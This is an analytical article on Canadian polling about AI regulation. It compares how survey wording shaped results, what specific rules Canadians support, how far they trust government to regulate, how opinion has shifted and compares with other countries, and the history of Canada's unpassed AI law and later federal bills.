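Quinnipiac and CBS News both asked what companies should do, barely a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. The obvious difference is that Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both of its cautious answers, giving a reason and an end point. Most of the gap is in the strictest answer, that companies should stop, which 30% chose in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll. The safety phrase apparently made stopping sound like a sensible precaution.

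Leger's phrase "ethically and safely" probably raised agreement too. Subtracting the same 22 points from 85% would leave 63%, but I would treat that as a low estimate. The two American pollsters used different samples as well as different wording, and supporting government regulation is a milder position than telling companies to stop.

YouGov ran two of the five polls less than three weeks apart and got 71% in the one for *The Economist* and 55% in the one for CBS. It asked about whether AI is advancing too quickly in the first and whether companies should slow down in the second, and some people evidently think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. *The Economist*'s sample was of registered voters and CBS's of all adults, which may account for a little of the difference. Among Republicans the figures were 59% and 41%, so a journalist could accurately report from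 the first poll that most Republicans are worried about the pace of AI, or from the second that most don't want a slowdown.

It also matters whether the question mentions the middle answer. *The Economist*'s question mentioned only "too quickly or too slowly", although respondents could also choose "about the right pace". AP-NORC and Fox News included the middle position in the question, and more people chose it.

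Other polls got results outside the range of these five. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll in which half of American voters said AI was moving too fast. Fox News asked a different question within weeks of its 59% result, and 80% of voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, against 20% for rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Roughly a fifth of voters, then, seem to want care without thinking that AI is moving too quickly.

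Support for pausing AI varies between polls in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Eleven months later, Public First found 48% in favour, even though AI risk was far more prominent in the news. The most likely reasons for the gap are that the institute's question tied the pause to proof of safety, while Public First's weighed a pause against major benefits.

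### The case for the simple question

Asking people whether governments should regulate a technology is the most direct way to find out what they think, and they can answer no, so the 85% is not just an artefact of the wording. A question that mentions a drawback of regulation, such as slower development, measures how people weigh that drawback. We would learn little from it about how they weigh others, such as higher prices or fewer jobs.

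There is also no neutral version of the question. The Angus Reid Institute used the words "must" and "heavily" and offered companies policing themselves as the alternative. Public First included an argument in its pause option. Every added detail gives some respondents a reason to agree or disagree that has nothing to do with whether they accept regulation in principle.

A general question about AI safety gets similar support in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, in the same survey that found the 77% for stopping or slowing down. The same people answered both questions, so neither sampling nor events can explain the nine-point gap. More Americans support safety standards than a slowdown, and a poll that asked only about a slowdown would have missed that.

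The strongest point in the question's favour is that respondents still preferred caution when other questions offered an alternative. Caution led self-regulation by 52 points and economic benefits by 20, and a majority chose it over national advantage. If the 85% were seriously misleading about the *direction* of Canadian opinion, at least one of these fairly different questions should have shown a preference for the alternative.

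I don't think the defence applies to strength of support, though. It is easy to answer "Yes, strongly" to a proposal with no stated downside, and the 57% who did so might feel less strongly about a law that had drawbacks for them. Kohut's 60% for a high priority is at least consistent with strong support, but respondents there could give several things a high priority.

### What each wording measures

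The Canadian questions below each ask people to accept something different, so their percentages don't measure the same opinion.

| Question to Canadians | Cautious answer | What that answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leger, August 2025: should governments regulate AI for ethical and safe use? | 85% | Acceptance that governments have some role |
| Research Co., September 2025: slow down or abandon AI, or develop it as quickly as possible? | 62% | Dislike of all-out speed, with no option for the present pace |
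| North Poll, November 2025: a sceptical or a supportive government? | 60% | Putting protection ahead of economic benefit |
| North Poll, November 2025: how high a priority is a law for ethical and safe use? | 60% | Urgency, though without a limit on how many things can be urgent |
| Angus Reid Institute, May 2026: heavy regulation or self-regulation? | 68% | Preference for strict government rules over none |
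| Public First, September 2026: fall behind for safety, or take risks to stay ahead? | 53% | Willingness to give up a national advantage |
| Public First, September 2026: pause AI development or continue? | 45–51% | Support for stopping further progress for now |

None of these questions mentioned a personal downside of regulation, such as a higher subscription price or the loss of a chatbot the respondent uses every day.

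## Which rules do Canadians support, and whom do they trust to make them?

Canadians usually support specific AI rules almost as much as they support AI regulation in general. Pollsters have asked about penalties, age limits, design requirements and even a tax, and most of these proposals had the support of at least two-thirds of respondents. Canadians have much less confidence in the people who would make and enforce the rules. In May 2026, about three-quarters said no government could regulate AI quickly enough.

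### Penalties and liability

Most people supported the two specific rules in the August 2025 poll, and few objected. In Leger's tables, 80% supported penalties for knowingly passing off AI output as human-checked fact, while 8% disagreed. Keeping chatbots out of children's games, websites and toys had 73% support, with 13% against. The rest did not know or would not say.

The word "knowingly" makes the penalties easy to support. Someone who knowingly passes off unchecked output as checked is lying, and plenty of people would want to punish that lie whatever technology was involved. The proposal would not penalize a lawyer who honestly believed that a court case invented by a chatbot was real. It also doesn't cover the company that built the chatbot, so the 80% figure is weaker evidence about rules for AI developers than it looks.

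Overall, 57% of respondents held the AI company responsible for harm, but the share rose with age, from 46% of people under 35 to 65% of those aged 55 and over. The younger group was more likely than the oldest to blame the user (22% against 14%) or the government (15% against 6%). Even so, about twice as many people under 35 blamed the company as blamed the user.

Leger left out businesses that use AI built by another company, which often matter in practice. For example, a bank's chatbot that gives a customer ruinous advice may run on a model the bank bought from a developer. Some respondents would probably count the bank as the AI company and others as the user. A liability law has to settle that question, and it can also split the blame, which respondents could not do.

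The preference for blaming companies seems to hold when the question changes. Lavigne and colleagues, at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, surveyed 1,454 Canadians from 28 November to 7 December 2025 and asked who was primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people. 56% chose the AI companies, 12% parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% the government. They call this an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for binding obligations on companies in their policy brief. That is too strong, because the majority was only 56% and a person can blame companies without wanting a new law.

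### Chatbots and the young

The brief's questions about rules provide better evidence for its case. Among respondents, 69% wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people and 6% wanted looser ones. Support was higher for specific safeguards, ranging from 74% to 80% for measures such as age verification, parental oversight, content restrictions and limits on data collection (80%).

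It is unusual for the details of a policy to be more popular than the general idea. One likely reason for it here is that people need some idea of the present rules to judge whether they should be stricter, but not to judge whether a chatbot should collect a child's data. In KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025), 92% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or policy governing AI in Canada.

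Support was 62% for teaching AI literacy, 60% for independent oversight and only 46% for special chatbots for young people. The last figure is some evidence that the high ones don't just reflect a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

Leger's *Canadians' Opinions on a Social Media Ban for Children* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,848 Canadians conducted on 1–4 May 2026. In it, 69% of respondents supported barring children under 16 from AI chatbots, and 24% were opposed. Strong supporters made up 44% of all respondents. Support for a social media ban was almost the same, at 70%.

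Leger got a similar result from an earlier question that didn't mention a ban. When asked the minimum age for using chatbots independently, 26% of respondents said 16 and 40% said 17 or older. That means 66% would keep under-16s from using them alone, close to the 69% who later supported the ban. Respondents were stricter about chatbots than about social media, for which 29% chose 17 or older.

Support for AI regulation in general is a poor predictor of support for the chatbot ban. In August 2025, support for government regulation was highest in Quebec and lowest in Alberta. Their positions reversed on the chatbot ban, which 75% of Albertans and 61% of Quebecers supported. That 14-point gap is probably not noise, since its margin of error is about ±9 points if the two groups are treated as random samples. But the reversal may be specific to age limits, because Albertans were no more likely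 than Quebecers in August to support banning chatbots from children's products (64% against 69%).

Parents, who would have to live with a ban, supported one for chatbots at the same rate as Canadians overall. Of the 380 respondents with a child of 16 or younger at home, 69% supported it and 28% opposed it. Their opposition was slightly higher than the national figure, mainly because fewer of them were undecided. For social media, 27% of parents opposed a ban, compared with 23% of all respondents. Narcity's story made this gap look wider by comparing parents with people without children that age, of whom it said 20% were opposed. But that group has only 119 people in Leger's table, far too few to be all the respondents without young children.

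Leger mentioned a drawback only after people had given their view of the ban, when it asked whether they were concerned that losing chatbots could limit young people's access to useful tools for learning, communication or creativity. Of all respondents, 39% were concerned and 53% were not. Among parents, 52% were concerned, so at least 21% of parents must have supported the ban despite this concern.

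### Changing the product, or keeping children away from it

Canadians support making companies change their chatbots at least as much as they support banning children from using them. Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies*, questioned 1,306 people in May 2026, just before the government introduced Bill C-34. The survey mainly concerned social media, but 83% wanted the same or similar rules for AI chatbots.

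| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Design codes that make platforms suitable for a child's age | 84% |
| Stronger legal liability for platforms | 82% |
| A full ban on under-age users | 76% |
| A temporary ban on children until a platform shows its product is safe | 76% |
| An independent regulator with the power to fine | 72% |

Support fell when respondents considered particular features. 74% wanted limits on contact with strangers, but only 58% wanted limits on personalised feeds and 57% on features that keep people in the app longer. Contact with strangers is a familiar danger, while many adults enjoy their feeds, which may partly explain the difference.

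A group of 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23 has also asked for design changes. They discussed technology policy at meetings between November 2025 and March 2026, and their report called on the government to make AI companies curb addictive chatbot design, including by letting users decide how responsive and conversational a chatbot is (Global News, 2026). They had time to consider the details, which survey respondents rarely do, but they aren't a representative sample of young Canadians.

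In both of the Centre's surveys, enforcement bodies got less support than specific rules, which hints that some people don't fully trust those bodies. In the first survey, 60% supported independent oversight, while 74–80% supported specific safeguards. In the second, 72% supported a regulator with the power to issue fines, 12 points below support for design codes.

Much of this evidence concerns children, and adults readily accept limits for children that they might resent for themselves. One exception is a question about work, on which the Angus Reid Institute found in May 2026 that 79% agreed that governments should tax companies more heavily if they replace employees with AI. Among Conservative voters, 72% agreed, though only 52% had chosen heavy regulation in the same survey. The tax question offered no opposing policy or "not sure" option, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still,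 the 20-point difference suggests that many Conservatives who are wary of "heavy regulation" don't mind imposing a cost on companies when they can see its purpose.

### Ottawa, the provinces or the companies?

In Leger's May 2026 survey, 55% wanted the federal government to set the rules on children's access to social media and chatbots, 24% preferred the provinces, and 21% did not know. Federal rules had the most support in every region, including Quebec (54%). Support was lowest in Alberta, where 45% preferred federal rules and 30% preferred provincial ones.

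The wording favoured the federal option, because Leger offered a national policy "to ensure a consistent standard across the country" but gave no reason for leaving the matter to the provinces. But Leger also asked whether the matter should "remain" provincial, which implied that the provinces were already in charge. The federal culture minister, Marc Miller, had just said the opposite about social media, after Manitoba's premier announced his own ban. The 31-point lead is probably too large for the wording to explain, but support for a national policy might well have been below 55% with neutral wording.

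Canadians had less faith in the companies. Sixty percent were not confident that social media and AI companies could carry out effective age checks and enforcement, while 31% were confident. Since 69% supported the chatbot ban, at least 29% of all respondents supported it but doubted that companies could enforce it effectively. Among people aged 55 and over, 74% supported the ban and 72% lacked confidence in the companies, so at least 46% held both views.

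The government could avoid that doubt by checking ages itself. Chan and colleagues found that Canadians leaned towards a government-run check that gives a platform only a pass or fail result for each user. But opinion on the method was scattered, and one in five people were unsure.

### Three measures of trust in government

The most favourable figure for Canada comes from the Pew Research Center's 25-country survey. Interviewers telephoned Canadians between January and April 2025 and asked how much they trusted Canada to regulate the use of AI effectively. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that 64% had at least some trust, 23% had little or none, and 13% were not sure. Across the 25 countries, the share with at least some trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, with a median of 55%.

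Americans trusted their own country far less, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI and 47% distrusting it. Party explains part of this, since 54% of Republicans trusted it but only 36% of Democrats did, two months into a Republican presidency. Trust among Republicans was still 10 points below the Canadian average.

Canadians also trusted Canada to regulate AI more than they trusted any of the foreign regulators on Pew's list. The European Union came closest, at 57%, followed by the United States at 33% and China at 17%. Even among Canadians who were more concerned than excited about AI, 60% trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 79% of those who were mainly excited.

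The communications agency Proof Strategies surveyed 1,501 Canadians online in January 2026 for its *2026 CanTrust Index Results Report* (2026), and a far lower share, only 32%, trusted the federal government to regulate AI companies. That was the lowest figure for any of nine industries, just behind internet and social media companies at 34%. Airports were highest at 52%, and banks, railways and drug companies were all at 48% or 49%. Narcity's *Canadians' trust in public institutions is up* (2026) described the AI figure as "slightly lower" than those for airports, banks and the rest, but the gaps were 16 to 20 points.

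Much of the difference between Pew's 64% and Proof Strategies' 32% probably comes from how the two organisations counted. Proof Strategies used a scale from 1 to 7 and counted only 5, 6 and 7 as trust. A person with lukewarm confidence might well answer 4 on that scale and be left out, but would tell Pew's interviewer "some trust" and be counted. Only 18% of Canadians told Pew they had "a lot" of trust, so most of its 64% came from people who answered "some". Pew also asked about "Canada" rather than the federal government, and right beside the United States and China, which may have raised its figure.

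A May 2026 poll by the Angus Reid Institute asked people to choose between two statements about governments around the world. Most (74%) chose the statement that no government is "truly equipped" to make rules as fast as AI changes, while only 14% thought governments could do so.

| Survey | What people judged | Trusting answer | Distrusting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues, January–April 2025 | Canada's ability to regulate AI use effectively | 64% | 23% |
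| Proof Strategies, January 2026 | The federal government as regulator of AI companies | 32% | – |
| Angus Reid Institute, May 2026 | Whether any government can keep pace with AI | 14% | 74% |
| Leger, May 2026 | Whether companies can enforce age limits | 31% | 60% |

### How 64% and 74% can both be right

Pew asked about trust in one country, and the Angus Reid Institute asked whether any government in the world is fast enough to keep up with AI. A Canadian can think that Ottawa is honest and reasonably competent, more so than Washington, and also that AI is changing faster than any legislature can write laws. If opinion had been the same in both surveys, at least 38% of Canadians would have held both views. Most of them could be people with "some" trust, who may still have plenty of doubts. The share with "a lot" of trust, 18%, is not much larger than the 14% who told the Angus Reid Institute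 that governments can keep up.

The institute's answer options also made people more likely to give the pessimistic answer. Someone who thought governments would manage some parts of AI well and others badly could only choose an unqualified yes, an unqualified no, or "not sure".

Opinion may also have changed, since the surveys were more than a year apart. The first was by telephone and the second online, where people tend to be franker. Separating these effects would require asking the same people both questions.

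Many Canadians who want the government to regulate AI companies are also uneasy about the government using AI itself. In autumn 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked Canadians about their government's future use of AI. OECD (2026) reports that 34% were confident that it would protect personal information, 36% that it would be open about how it used AI, and 38% that humans would stay in control. In the same survey, 50% trusted the federal government in general. The Angus Reid Institute found that 70% wanted Ottawa to be cautious about adopting AI.

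### Does low trust weaken the case for rules?

If regulators always lag behind, companies will pay to comply with rules written for last year's products, and the public will get little protection in return. People might even be worse off if a law made them feel safe when they weren't. Anyone who supports regulation only because they expect it to work should support it less if they conclude that it won't.

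Most Canadians don't seem to oppose regulation just because they doubt governments can keep up with AI. The Angus Reid Institute put both questions to the same respondents, and since 68% wanted heavy regulation and 74% thought no government could keep pace, at least 42% must have said both. These views are compatible, because the alternative in the institute's question was to let technology companies regulate themselves, and slow government regulation can still be better than none.

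The Proof Strategies rankings also suggest that the 32% figure may partly reflect a lack of AI regulation rather than disapproval of it. Airports, banks and railways have had regulators for decades, and people can judge those regulators by their records. Canada had no general AI law in January 2026, so respondents had little record to judge. Fewer than half of Canadians trusted the federal government to regulate even railways, but that is a weak argument for abolishing rail safety rules.

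Low trust in government is a reason to favour rules that depend less on a quick, expert regulator. Detailed technical standards need a regulator who understands each new model and revises the standards quickly, and most Canadians doubt a government can do this. Liability depends less on speed, because a court can consider who caused a harm even if nobody foresaw the technology. A ban that lasts until a company shows its product is safe depends on speed even less, since a slow regulator delays access to the product while the public stays protected. Chan and colleagues found 82% support for stronger liability and 76% for a temporary ban of this kind on children's access to social media.

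Lawsuits and temporary bans both require a capable state. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and victims may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused it. Under a temporary ban, somebody still has to decide what counts as safe and whether a company's evidence is good enough.

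## How has Canadian opinion moved, and how does it compare with other countries?

Canadians' use of AI more than doubled between February 2023 and August 2025. Their opinion of it worsened in the first year and then barely changed. During 2026 they became somewhat less excited about AI and much more likely to name it as a top threat to the country. Whether support for regulation rose or fell over these years is unclear, because Leger appears to have asked its regulation question only once.

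### Leger's four surveys

Leger has asked Canadians four times whether they have ever used an AI tool and whether such tools are good or bad for society.

| | February 2023 | February 2024 | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI tool | 25% | 30% | 47% | 57% |
| Good for society | 36% | 31% | 32% | 34% |
| Bad for society | 25% | 32% | 35% | 36% |
| No opinion | 39% | 37% | 33% | 31% |

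Each survey had about 1,500 respondents, so sampling noise alone can produce a change of about three points. The share saying AI is "bad for society" rose by 11 points, far more than that. Seven of those points came in the first year, when "good for society" also fell by five. Since February 2024, both shares have risen slightly as fewer people were unsure. "Good for society" ended two points below where it began, a difference too small to mean much.

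When the February 2024 results came out, Christian Bourque of Leger told infonews.ca, a British Columbia news site, that "people have fairly deep-rooted fears about the use of AI in our society." That survey already showed an age gap, with 42% of younger respondents and 23% of older ones calling AI good for society. Eighteen months later, the figures were 45% and 25%.

Approval of AI did not rise even though the share of Canadians who had used it grew by 32 percentage points. In August 2025, 49% of people who had used an AI tool thought AI was good for society, compared with 14% of those who never had. If trying AI had caused that 35-point gap, the growth in users should have raised national approval by about 11 points (0.32 × 35).

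The simplest explanation is that people who already liked the idea of AI were the first to try it. When one of them starts using ChatGPT, users gain a supporter and non-users lose one, but the national figure stays the same. Alternatively, using AI may have won people over while news about it put off roughly as many others. Leger drew a new sample each time, so its surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the series gives little support to the hope that Canadians will come to approve of AI just by using it.

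Canadians became more comfortable with AI in their own lives. Between March and August 2025, the share who would trust it with household tasks rose from 53% to 64%, although some of the increase was a recovery, since infonews.ca reported 58% for February 2024. The share who found the prospect of having AI in their lives scary fell from 71% to 66%. But the shares worried about privacy, jobs and society's dependence on AI each changed by only one percentage point.

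Leger's tables show the March 2025 result beside each question it repeated in August. The regulation question has no March column, so we can't tell from the tables whether the 85% is a change. Worries about AI hardly changed between March and August, so support for regulation probably didn't change much either, but that is a guess.

### Less excitement, more use

The research company Ipsos repeats many questions every year in its AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. In the results published that June, 26% of Canadians said they were excited about AI products and services, down five points from a year earlier, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy to be released as survey suggests public trust gap*. If Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 Canadians each time, as it usually does in larger countries, the margin of error on that change is about ±4 points. Excitement probably fell,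 then, but perhaps by much less than five points.

The Angus Reid Institute measured AI use again in July 2026. Strickland (2026), in *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 16% of respondents used AI several times a day, up from 10% in the institute's survey the previous autumn. That six-point increase is too large to be noise for any ordinary sample size, and it means heavy use grew by more than half in about nine months.

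Respondents remained wary of AI's long-term effects. In the July survey, 56% said AI was more likely to create inequality, and 68% rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from it. Respondents' own habits partly supported this view, since people with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to use AI tools actively. Those with lower incomes and less schooling more often encountered AI passively, in apps and programs that included it without their asking for it. Respondents also worried that relying on AI would affect critical thinking (41%) and said it was getting harder to tell real content from AI-generated material (36%).

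The share of Canadians who agreed that AI will make life easier for everyone rose slightly between late 2025 and early 2026. The Angus Reid Institute's *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (2025) reported 31% agreement among 2,028 Canadians surveyed in late October 2025. *Canadians and AI* (2026), from the commercial firm Angus Reid, which runs the panel that the institute uses, reported 35% agreement with the same statement in early 2026. With two samples of about 2,000, the margin of error on the change is about ±3 points, so the four-point rise is only just outside it.

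The share of people who find AI convenient can rise even as fewer find it exciting. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals and write emails may agree that AI makes life easier and still dread its effect on the job market.

### "One of the greatest threats to Canada"

The polling firm Abacus Data measured the largest change of 2026. In *What Canadians Are Thinking Before Budget Day*, its chief executive, Coletto (2026), describes a survey that asked about 1,800 Canadians to identify the two greatest threats facing the country. The share choosing AI rose from 10% in April to 26% in the new survey, published in early November. The share choosing Donald Trump and the United States rose from 46% to 59%.

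This put AI second on the list, 33 points behind Trump and the United States. LeBrun (2026) reported under the headline *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* that Canadians "now identify AI as 'one of the greatest threats to Canada'", but only about one in four chose it.

The share of Canadians who think AI is dangerous is surely higher than 26%. Respondents could pick only two dangers, so someone who was very worried about AI but even more worried about Trump and the cost of living would not count. Public First's September poll, for example, found that nearly two-thirds of Canadians saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Abacus's question is better evidence of salience, meaning how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, than of how many people think AI is dangerous.

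The two-choice limit also affects the trend, because a threat can gain only if others lose or if more people use both choices. AI and the United States together gained 29 points, so the other threats must have lost most or all of that. AI could have risen partly because another fear faded, but that alone seems unlikely to have more than doubled its share while Trump was also taking up more of the choices.

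A slightly bigger worry is that the April question may have been worded differently. LeBrun links the 10% to an Abacus report on the biggest threats to Canadians' "quality of life", while Coletto says the November question was about threats to the country. A change in wording could explain some of the rise, because a person might expect AI to harm Canada without expecting it to make their own life worse. But Coletto compares the two figures directly, so the question was probably the same.

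AI's rise also didn't come mainly from people who dislike the government. Among those who strongly approved of Prime Minister Mark Carney's government, 36% chose AI, ten points more than among Canadians overall, according to LeBrun. Nearly a third of Liberal, NDP and Bloc Québécois voters chose it too, making it their second most common choice. This fits the party pattern on heavy regulation.

People can see AI as a threat without considering it a priority. In a separate Abacus question about the most important issues, 63% of respondents selected the rising cost of living, 38% the economy, 38% Donald Trump, 33% housing affordability and 31% healthcare. AI was not among the five leading issues that Coletto lists.

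Abacus's results don't explain why AI rose as a concern, but Coletto connects the rise to a wider sense that outside forces could reshape people's economic security. In January, well before the rise, he told CityNews that there was "more concern than there is optimism" about AI. Canadians are also wary of the data centres that run AI. In the Angus Reid Institute's June release, two-thirds said they would oppose one where they live.

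### Canada beside other countries

Of the 32 countries in the 2026 AI Monitor, Canada had the highest share of people who said AI made them nervous. Global News reports that share as 67%, compared with an average of 50%. Across all the countries, about as many people were excited as nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). In Canada, the share who were nervous was 41 points higher than the share who were excited.

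Canadians were also the most pessimistic about AI's economic effects. Only 14% expected AI to improve Canada's economy in the next three to five years, and 11% expected it to improve the job market, both the lowest shares in any of the 32 countries. This pessimism is a problem for the government, which argues for AI mostly on economic grounds.

Canada is an extreme case of a regional pattern. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about AI and to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Some of that difference may come from the surveys themselves. In poorer countries, online samples tend to include too many educated city dwellers, who are often keener on new technology, and people in some countries give more positive answers on any subject. Neither problem explains why Canadians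 were more nervous than people in every other rich country surveyed, since online samples in rich countries are more alike.

Other countries have tended to move in the opposite direction. In many of the 30 countries that Ipsos had surveyed by 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI). Ipsos, however, says attitudes worldwide shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. Leger's polls show a similar pattern, although the sudden shift came slightly later.

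A survey by the polling company Gallup also suggests that Canada's mood is unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. In 25 of them, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. But Gallup and Ipsos asked about feelings in different ways, so Ipsos's Canadian figures aren't directly comparable with Gallup's results.

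One proposed explanation for Canadians' pessimism about AI is that they know little about it. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ranked Canada fourth-lowest of 47 countries in AI training and literacy, according to KPMG's *The state of AI trust and literacy in Canada* (2025). When it announced the results, KPMG argued that Canadians would be more likely to trust and use AI if they knew more about it.

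This is probably partly right, but the Canadian surveys support it only weakly. In Leger's polling, people who used AI were much more positive about it than those who didn't, but that may simply reflect who chooses to try it, and approval did not rise despite the huge growth in use. The Angus Reid Institute's October survey asked whether people trusted AI's information on four subjects, including health and current events. On each subject, at least three in ten of those who called themselves very familiar with AI were mistrustful. Better training might still help, since these findings concern use and familiarity rather than training. KPMG also sells AI advice to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that Canadians need to learn about AI and adopt it.

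Because Leger asked its regulation question only in Canada, the 85% can't be ranked internationally. Americans supported AI safety standards about as strongly in Quinnipiac's poll, so we shouldn't assume the Canadian figure is high because Canadians are so nervous about AI. Canadians' trust in their own country to regulate AI was also above the median in Pew's survey, which shows that they are not pessimistic about everything to do with AI.

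### Trends that come from changing the question

A reader who puts Canadian polls in date order can find several dramatic changes that no pollster measured.

| Earlier result | Later result | Apparent change | How the questions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% had ever used AI in a personal context (Leger, August 2025) | 65% had used it outside work in the past three months (Angus Reid Institute, October 2025) | Personal use jumped by 19 points in two months | Leger asked about "tools" and the institute about "platforms", using different panels |
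| 78% agreed that AI threatens jobs (Leger, August 2025) | 86% expected a net loss of jobs (Angus Reid Institute, October 2025) | Fear for jobs grew | The institute's two answers, job loss and job creation, add up to 100%, while Leger's respondents could say they didn't know |
| 78% expected a prosperity gap between people comfortable with AI and people who aren't (Angus Reid Institute, October 2025) | 56% thought AI more likely to create inequality (Angus Reid Institute, July 2026) | Concern about inequality fell | The first question was about one particular gap, the second about society in general |
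| 85% wanted governments to regulate AI (Leger, August 2025) | 68% wanted heavy regulation (Angus Reid Institute, May 2026) | Support for regulation fell by 17 points | The second question proposed stricter rules and mentioned slower development |

The first row shows how large these differences can be. Anyone who used AI in the past three months has also used it at some point, so the stricter question should have produced the lower number. Some people did start using AI in those two months, but a 19-point jump is not believable when Leger's figure for personal use had risen by ten points in the previous five months. For the same reason, the 70% adoption rate in Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* doesn't belong in Leger's series as the next point after 57%, even though it would appear to fit the trend.

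Even two Leger polls can be hard to compare. In Leger's annual study of social media habits, 40% of Canadians viewed the use of AI positively and 40% viewed it negatively, according to infonews.ca's *Canadians evenly split on artificial intelligence, survey finds*. Both figures are higher than the 34% and 36% in Leger's August 2025 poll. The likely reason is that people find it easier to say how they view AI than to judge whether it is good for society, not that AI gained both supporters and opponents.

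## What law did Canada have then, and what has Ottawa done since?

Canada had no general AI law when Leger asked its question in August 2025, and it still has none in December 2026. Between those dates, the federal government published a national AI strategy and introduced two narrower bills, an online safety bill that covers AI chatbots and a privacy bill. Neither is law yet, so federal protection from AI has changed little since the poll came out.

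### The law that lapsed

The previous government had tried to pass a general AI law. In June 2022, it introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). According to Mondaq's *Canada's Proposed Privacy Law Moves To Second Reading*, François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, told the House of Commons that AIDA would make Canada one of the first countries with a comprehensive AI law.

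AIDA was mainly about "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- assess the risk that it would harm people or produce biased results, and take steps to reduce that risk
- check whether those steps were working, and keep records
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to

A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5% for the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a dangerous system that went on to cause serious harm, and individuals could have gone to prison.

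But the bill left cabinet to define high-impact systems later by regulation, so a bank could not tell whether its credit-scoring software would be covered. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing. He also proposed separate duties for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

Critics also objected that the minister enforcing AIDA would also have been responsible for promoting the AI industry, that the government had consulted few people before drafting the act, and that it did not apply to federal departments.

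Members of Parliament were still studying Bill C-27 in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill, according to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq. Passing it sooner might not have changed much by the time of Leger's poll, because the government had said AIDA would take effect no earlier than 2025, and the act would have needed regulations first.

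### What already applied to AI

Older laws apply to AI as they do to any other tool. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

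Several other kinds of law were relevant in August 2025:

- **Privacy law.** A federal act from 2000 governs how businesses collect and use personal information, including information that people type into chatbots. The Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT under this act in 2023, but had no power to fine a company.
- **Consumer and criminal law.** Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a deepfake, and the Competition Act prohibits misleading advertising. It was doubtful whether the offence of sharing intimate images without consent covered AI-made fakes.
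- **Provincial law.** Since 2023 Quebec has required organisations to tell people when a computer alone has made a decision about them, and to explain the decision if asked. Ontario had passed a law requiring larger employers to disclose in job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants, but it took effect only in January 2026.
- **The voluntary code.** In September 2023 the federal government published a code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Companies that signed it promised to assess risks and test their systems, among other things. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and a company could simply not sign.

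Most of the binding rules on this list work only after something has gone wrong. The passenger had to discover that the chatbot was wrong, bring a case and win it. AIDA would have required companies to look for problems in advance, which no federal law did for AI in general.

### Less emphasis on regulation

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. In a speech the following month, he said the government would stop "over-indexing" on warnings and regulation and focus on making sure the economy benefited from AI. He said that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, and that Canada would build its rules in steps.

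In its report on Leger's poll, CFJC Today described a global shift towards AI adoption and away from safety and governance. It said it was unclear whether the Canadian government would bring back AIDA in any form, and the reply from Solomon's office to the poll did not make this clear.

Solomon's argument about the United States and China is stronger for rules on how AI models are trained than for rules on products sold in Canada. Canada has little influence over how an American company trains its models, and a company that found Canadian rules too burdensome could withhold a product. But Canada already sets conditions for the cars and medicines that foreign companies sell to Canadians, and it could do the same for chatbots. The government's later bills mostly take this approach.

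### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, after a public consultation the previous autumn. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called the strategy "light on timelines and details".

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is chiefly a plan to get Canadians to use AI. The government aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It presents safety as a means to that end, because people won't use technology they consider dangerous.

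Leger's August 2025 poll found a near-even split on whether AI is good for society, which the government cites to show how sceptical Canadians are. The same government passage leaves out the 85% who wanted regulation and concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on adoption. That reading is rather convenient, since some people who want rules presumably want them even if the result is less AI.

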